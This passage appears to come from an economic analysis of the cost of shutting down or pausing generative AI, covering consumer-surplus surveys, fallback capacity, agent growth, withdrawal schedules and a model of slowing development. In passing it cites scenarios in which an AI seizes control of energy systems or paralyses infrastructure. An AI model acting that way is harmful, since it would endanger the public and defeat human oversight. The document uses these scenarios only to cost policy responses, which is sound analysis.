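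This calculation measures the fall in annual output, not the total output the world loses over the period. If GDP dropped by five percentage points a year for three years, the cumulative loss would be 30% of a year's output (5 + 10 + 15), or about $33 trillion. Stix and colleagues call their figure extremely conservative for a scenario that lasts decades. It is also based on an analogy with a depression in which factories stood idle for lack of customers and banks failed, whereas an AI shutdown would begin with a missing input. For another scenario, in which a security AI paralyses American infrastructure, they scaled up the cost of two hurricanes to the whole country. They averaged the two results, which differed about twentyfold depending on the hurricane used, at $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion.

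This may not matter much for their own purpose, which was to place scenarios on a logarithmic scale of severity from 0 to 100. On that scale, $16.7 trillion scores about 90 and twice as much scores about 92. It becomes a problem when someone quotes $16.7 trillion as the cost of switching off AI.

Under the formula above, with the same one-year assumptions about fallback and knock-on losses, a shutdown would cost 15% of GDP in its first year if people used AI for about half of all work and half the value of that work disappeared when they did it by hand. The current US figures are 6.3% of work and 26% of its value.

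## How the cost changes as adoption grows

The estimate of $35 billion for a month without generative AI applies to the United States in 2026. Whether AI is becoming too costly to switch off depends on how that figure changes from year to year, and a growing number of users doesn't settle the question. Leaving aside recapture and restart costs, a given shutdown costs

C = U × V × (1 − f),

where *U* is the number of users, *V* is the value each of them gets from AI over the period, and *f* is the share of that value that fallback saves.

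The three terms multiply, so a change in the last one can outweigh changes in the other two. Suppose the number of users grows by 20% and value per user by 10%, while the share of value that fallback saves drops from 80% to 70%. Each user now loses 30% of the value instead of 20%, and the total cost almost doubles (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.98). If that share rises from 80% to 90% with the same growth in users and value, the cost falls by about a third (1.2 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.66). Cost grows faster than adoption whenever the loss per user, V(1 − f), is rising.

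The cost of an AI shutdown to American businesses may soon depend less on the number of users than on how much each user would lose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. But existing users are using it more. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

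### The one measured series

The only repeated measurement of what people would lose is the Stanford survey of how much money US users would accept to go a month without generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published these figures for its first two rounds.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
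| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The annual total rose by $56.1 billion, which splits into three parts:

- **Higher value per user:** 98.78 million × $26.50 × 12 = $31.4 billion.
- **More users:** 16.55 million × $98.00 × 12 = $19.5 billion.
- **Both together:** 16.55 million × $26.50 × 12 = $5.3 billion. This is the extra value that the new users get because they arrived after the value had gone up.

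The split depends on adoption rates that don't match the survey dates. The 2025 total uses the February rate, when 48% of adults used generative AI. The same source gives 52% for May and 55% for August, so about 54% seems a better figure for the July survey. That raises the 2025 total to about $131 billion and cuts the increase to $42 billion, of which new users account for only $5 billion. The March 2026 total uses the rate from November 2025, so it is also too low if adoption kept rising over the winter.

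Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that by July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, while the value per user had fallen slightly. The number of users must therefore have grown by more than 6% in four months. The fall in value per user could easily be chance, because with about 270 answers at each price, the margin of error on the average is roughly $12 either way.

Three rounds in twelve months can't establish a trend. An earlier estimate by members of the same team, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, but it doesn't help much because the early values were so unstable. In a small survey in December 2024, for example, the median user wanted just $0.52 to give up AI for a month.

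The series also can't show why the value rose. Respondents know they would still have search engines, colleagues and their own skills, so their answers measure V(1 − f) as a whole. A user who wants $125 instead of $98 may have found more uses for AI or may have forgotten how to manage without it. Only the second would support the claim that alternatives are disappearing. Researchers could separate the two by asking users how they would do each task without AI, and then having some of them try.

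### What pushes the cost up

A shutdown can become more expensive without any growth in AI use if AI stops advising people and starts acting alone. Suppose a firm passes $1 million of work through AI each month. While AI only advises, staff can do 75% of that work without it, so a month's shutdown costs the firm $250,000. If the firm then hands half of the work to unsupervised agents, and staff could do only 20% of that half themselves, the loss rises to $525,000.

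The capacity for this kind of work is growing fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with a new measure of how well each chip runs models, and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of a scarce type of memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make by the end of 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. If those agents ran the most capable models day and night, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

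Capacity sets only an upper limit on use. If a fifth of this hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye calculate that even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either prices will fall sharply or many of those agents will go unused, so growth in capacity is a poor measure of growth in reliance.

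The human fallback also gets worse as staff and manual procedures disappear. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that, in its model, a firm that minimises costs never returns work to a person once AI becomes cheaper, provided that human costs stay fixed and switching is nearly free. Assuming fixed human costs probably makes the fallback look better than it is, because it implies that the old employee is always available at the old price. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that cutting entry-level jobs leaves firms with fewer future experts and makes recovery more expensive. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that firms see the savings immediately but don't notice the lost skills while the AI keeps working. These are arguments about mechanisms, and the few measurements of skill loss cover doctors, students and pilots, not whole firms.

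AI systems are also coming to depend on other AI systems. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a "software production lock-in", in which a company depends on particular AI models to make its software as well as to run it. This dependence can make a backup plan fail. For example, a bank might keep an open-weight model on its own servers for emergencies but rely on a cloud agent to maintain those servers. The backup would pass a drill that disables only the bank's chatbot, but a real shutdown would also disable the agent that maintains the backup's servers.

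The hourly cost of a shutdown would rise most sharply if AI took over work in which minutes matter, such as dispatching ambulances or balancing a power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* estimates the cost of a scenario in which AI seizes control of energy systems and countries respond by removing it from critical infrastructure. It assumes that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, and multiplies the missing electricity by the value of lost load to get $2.26 trillion. This figure is the cost of the blackouts, so it is of little use for estimating what removing the AI would add. There is little evidence that AI already does such work unattended, and this is the least certain of the reasons the cost might rise.

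### What pushes the cost down

Losing one AI provider costs less when more of the others can replace it. Chatbot traffic has become much less concentrated, but rivals can take on a failed provider's users only if they have spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that global capacity to run models more than triples each year and finds signs that demand is growing even faster. In the earlier example, where a provider with 40% of the market fails, 28% of all use goes unserved if rivals have 20% spare capacity, and 37% if they have 5%.

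Better open-weight models help in wider shutdowns. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. The gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is at the optimistic end of the estimates:

- The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).
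- In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.
- An undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily.

A fixed lag behind the best models also costs more when those models improve faster. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Even so, a firm that falls back to models a few months behind keeps most of the benefits of AI. Developers who lost Fable 5 in June merged almost as much work with its predecessor. Backup is also getting cheaper. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any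 earlier transformative technology did.

Testing a fallback costs little compared with what it can save. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* suggests using some of the time AI saves to run drills without it, and watching for staff who approve its output instantly. In the earlier estimate, firms on average use AI for 6.3% of their work and would lose 26% of that work's value by doing it by hand. For a firm with those averages, four days of drills a year would cost about 0.03% of annual output. In the British studies of satellite navigation, better backup offset almost all of the extra loss from wider use.

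### Whether a shutdown can cost more than AI has added

A simple argument is that a shutdown would cost rich countries at most what generative AI has added since 2021. They managed without it then and could go back to working as they did.

The argument depends on the old capacity still existing. The insurer that dismissed its claims specialists can't go back to working as it did in 2021, when it still employed them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that a right to withdraw from AI is worth little unless people keep the knowledge and resources to work without it.

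It also assumes that the old capacity would be enough for today's needs. For example, an insurer might have had 100 employees who settled 100,000 claims a year before AI, and now have 80 employees and 150,000 claims. Without AI, those 80 employees could settle 80,000 claims if they had kept their skills, which is 20,000 fewer than before AI and just over half of the current total. Even if the insurer had kept all 100 employees, a third of the claims would go unsettled. Debt creates a similar problem, because a firm that borrowed against its AI-era income could go bankrupt if its income fell back to its 2021 level, even if it was financially comfortable then.

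The ceiling is lower than it looks, for two reasons. Software that AI has already written would keep running, and medicines that AI helped discover would still work. People would also have found other improvements since 2021 without AI, so the right comparison is with an economy that had developed without AI for those years. That economy would probably produce more than the real one did in 2021, so AI's contribution is probably smaller than all the growth since then.

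The argument works fairly well for households, since someone who loses a chatbot can usually go back to a search engine. For a whole economy, it is more plausible in the long run, after firms have had time to hire, train and reorganise. Until then, output can fall below its pre-AI level.

### Sudden and gradual withdrawal

An illustrative economy shows how. It would produce 100 without AI, once it had adjusted, and it produces 110 with AI. But firms have let so much of their old capacity go that if AI stopped today, output would drop to 92. They then rebuild, and half of the remaining shortfall disappears every six months. Output *t* months after the shutdown is

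Y = 100 − 8 × 2^(−t/6).

That gives 96 after six months, 98 after a year and 99.5 after two years. Compared with an economy that kept AI, the average loss over the first year is 14.3, although AI had added only 10. The extra 4.3 is lost because people have forgotten how to work without AI. The average loss falls to 11.1 in the second year and eventually settles at 10.

Notice helps because firms can rebuild while the AI is still running. If they rebuild at the same speed during the notice period, the results are as follows.

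| How AI is withdrawn | Output once AI is fully off | Average loss over the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 92.0 | 14.3 |
| At once, after six months' notice | 96.0 | 12.2 |
| At once, after a year's notice | 98.0 | 11.1 |
| In four equal cuts, three months apart | 94.9 | 12.8 |

The last row assumes that firms prepare for each cut only when it arrives. If they prepared for the later cuts in advance, a phase-out would do better than the row shows, though it would take away some of AI's benefits during those nine months. The table leaves out the wages of people who train for work that AI is still doing.

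However, firms may not use the notice. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* suggests that a firm has no reason to return work to people while AI remains cheaper. Only a firm that believes the shutdown will happen on the announced date will start early. If firms rebuild at half speed during six months' notice, output drops to 94.3 instead of 96. A government could speed up rebuilding by paying for training or requiring drills, but it could do much less if the system were dangerous enough to need an emergency order.

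### Three scenarios for the next three years

The following scenarios start from the earlier central estimate for a month without online generative AI in the United States, which is $33.2 billion before restart costs. They hold the size of the economy, recapture and knock-on losses constant, and change three inputs:

loss = $33.2 billion × (a ÷ 6.3%) × (d ÷ 26%) × ((1 − f) ÷ 79%).

As in that estimate, *a* is the AI-assisted share of work hours, *d* is the share of value lost when staff work by hand, and *f* is what other fallbacks save. The AI-assisted share grew at about 14% a year between August 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or about 33% a year if measured from November 2024, and the scenarios use both rates. The values of *d* and *f* are illustrative.

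| Scenario, after three years | *a* | *d* | *f* | One-month loss | Share of a month's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.3% | 26% | 21% | $33 billion | 1.3% |
| Slow adoption, better fallback | 9.3% | 26% | 60% | $25 billion | 1.0% |
| Fast adoption, same fallback | 14.8% | 26% | 21% | $78 billion | 3.1% |
| Fast adoption, worse fallback | 14.8% | 50% | 10% | $171 billion | 6.8% |

With slow adoption and better fallback, firms install open-weight models on their own servers and practise using them. The cost of a shutdown falls by a quarter even though use of AI grows by almost half. With fast adoption and unchanged fallback, the cost grows in proportion to use. In the last scenario, firms cut the staff who could have taken over the AI's work, and the cost grows more than fivefold while use grows 2.4-fold.

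The last two scenarios would look identical in a survey of AI use, although one costs more than twice as much as the other. An analyst has to measure *d* and *f* every year to know which one the country is heading for.

All three leave out agents that work unattended, because those agents don't take up anyone's hours. Suppose that losing them would cost $3 billion a month today. If that loss grew as fast as the capacity to run agents, 4.6-fold a year, it would reach about $290 billion a month after three years, far more than anything in the table. If the loss per unit of capacity halved each year, as cheap agents took on less valuable jobs, the monthly loss would instead reach about $37 billion. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these figures, so a forecast of this kind rests mostly on a guess about how useful additional agents will be.

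### The cost of slowing development

A government worried about future systems could leave existing services running and slow the development of new models, but users would miss out on some later improvements.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this cost. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. The monthly value of its services is

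√(quality × computing power used for customers),

so quadrupling the computing power doubles the value. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work 18 months later, and the quality of services has risen tenfold by then. Total computing power doubles every six months. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than a year.

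Gan's main policy puts all computing power into safety research for a while, then follows the original development path with a delay. The cheapest version pauses development for 7.5 months. It costs customers 4.1% of the value of their services over five years and about half of that value over the first two. A more cautious version, for a regulator who is less sure that safety research works, costs them 13% over five years and all of the value over the first two.

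These percentages combine delayed improvements with a complete loss of service. Customers get nothing for 7.5 months in the cheapest version and for 30 months in the cautious one, so both count as shutdowns under the definition used here. Their cost looks small over five years because, in the model, services become much more valuable later. The value customers would have received in the first 7.5 months at full speed is about 0.7% of the five-year total. The model also leaves out missed deadlines, lost skills, restart costs and losses at other firms, which account for much of the cost of a real shutdown.

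Gan's equations also give the cost of a policy that never interrupts service. Suppose the developer pauses capability research for a year and resumes it a year behind schedule, while customers keep their usual 45% of computing power. Customers lose about 48% of the value over two years and 6% over five. Under Gan's central assumption about how well safety research works, this policy would also keep the risk below the ceiling.

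The 48% loss is measured against services that are improving extremely fast, not against what people have now. During the year without capability research, the monthly value of services still doubles because computing power keeps growing. After two years it is 5.6 times its starting level, compared with 12.6 times if research continues at full speed. Customers don't have to find a fallback or firms rehire former staff.

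Gan took the main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the results judgments rather than estimates. A year's delay would cost customers less if progress were slower. The model accounts for rival developers only through its one-year limit on delay, so it can't be used to estimate how much business a company that slowed down would lose to a competitor that didn't.
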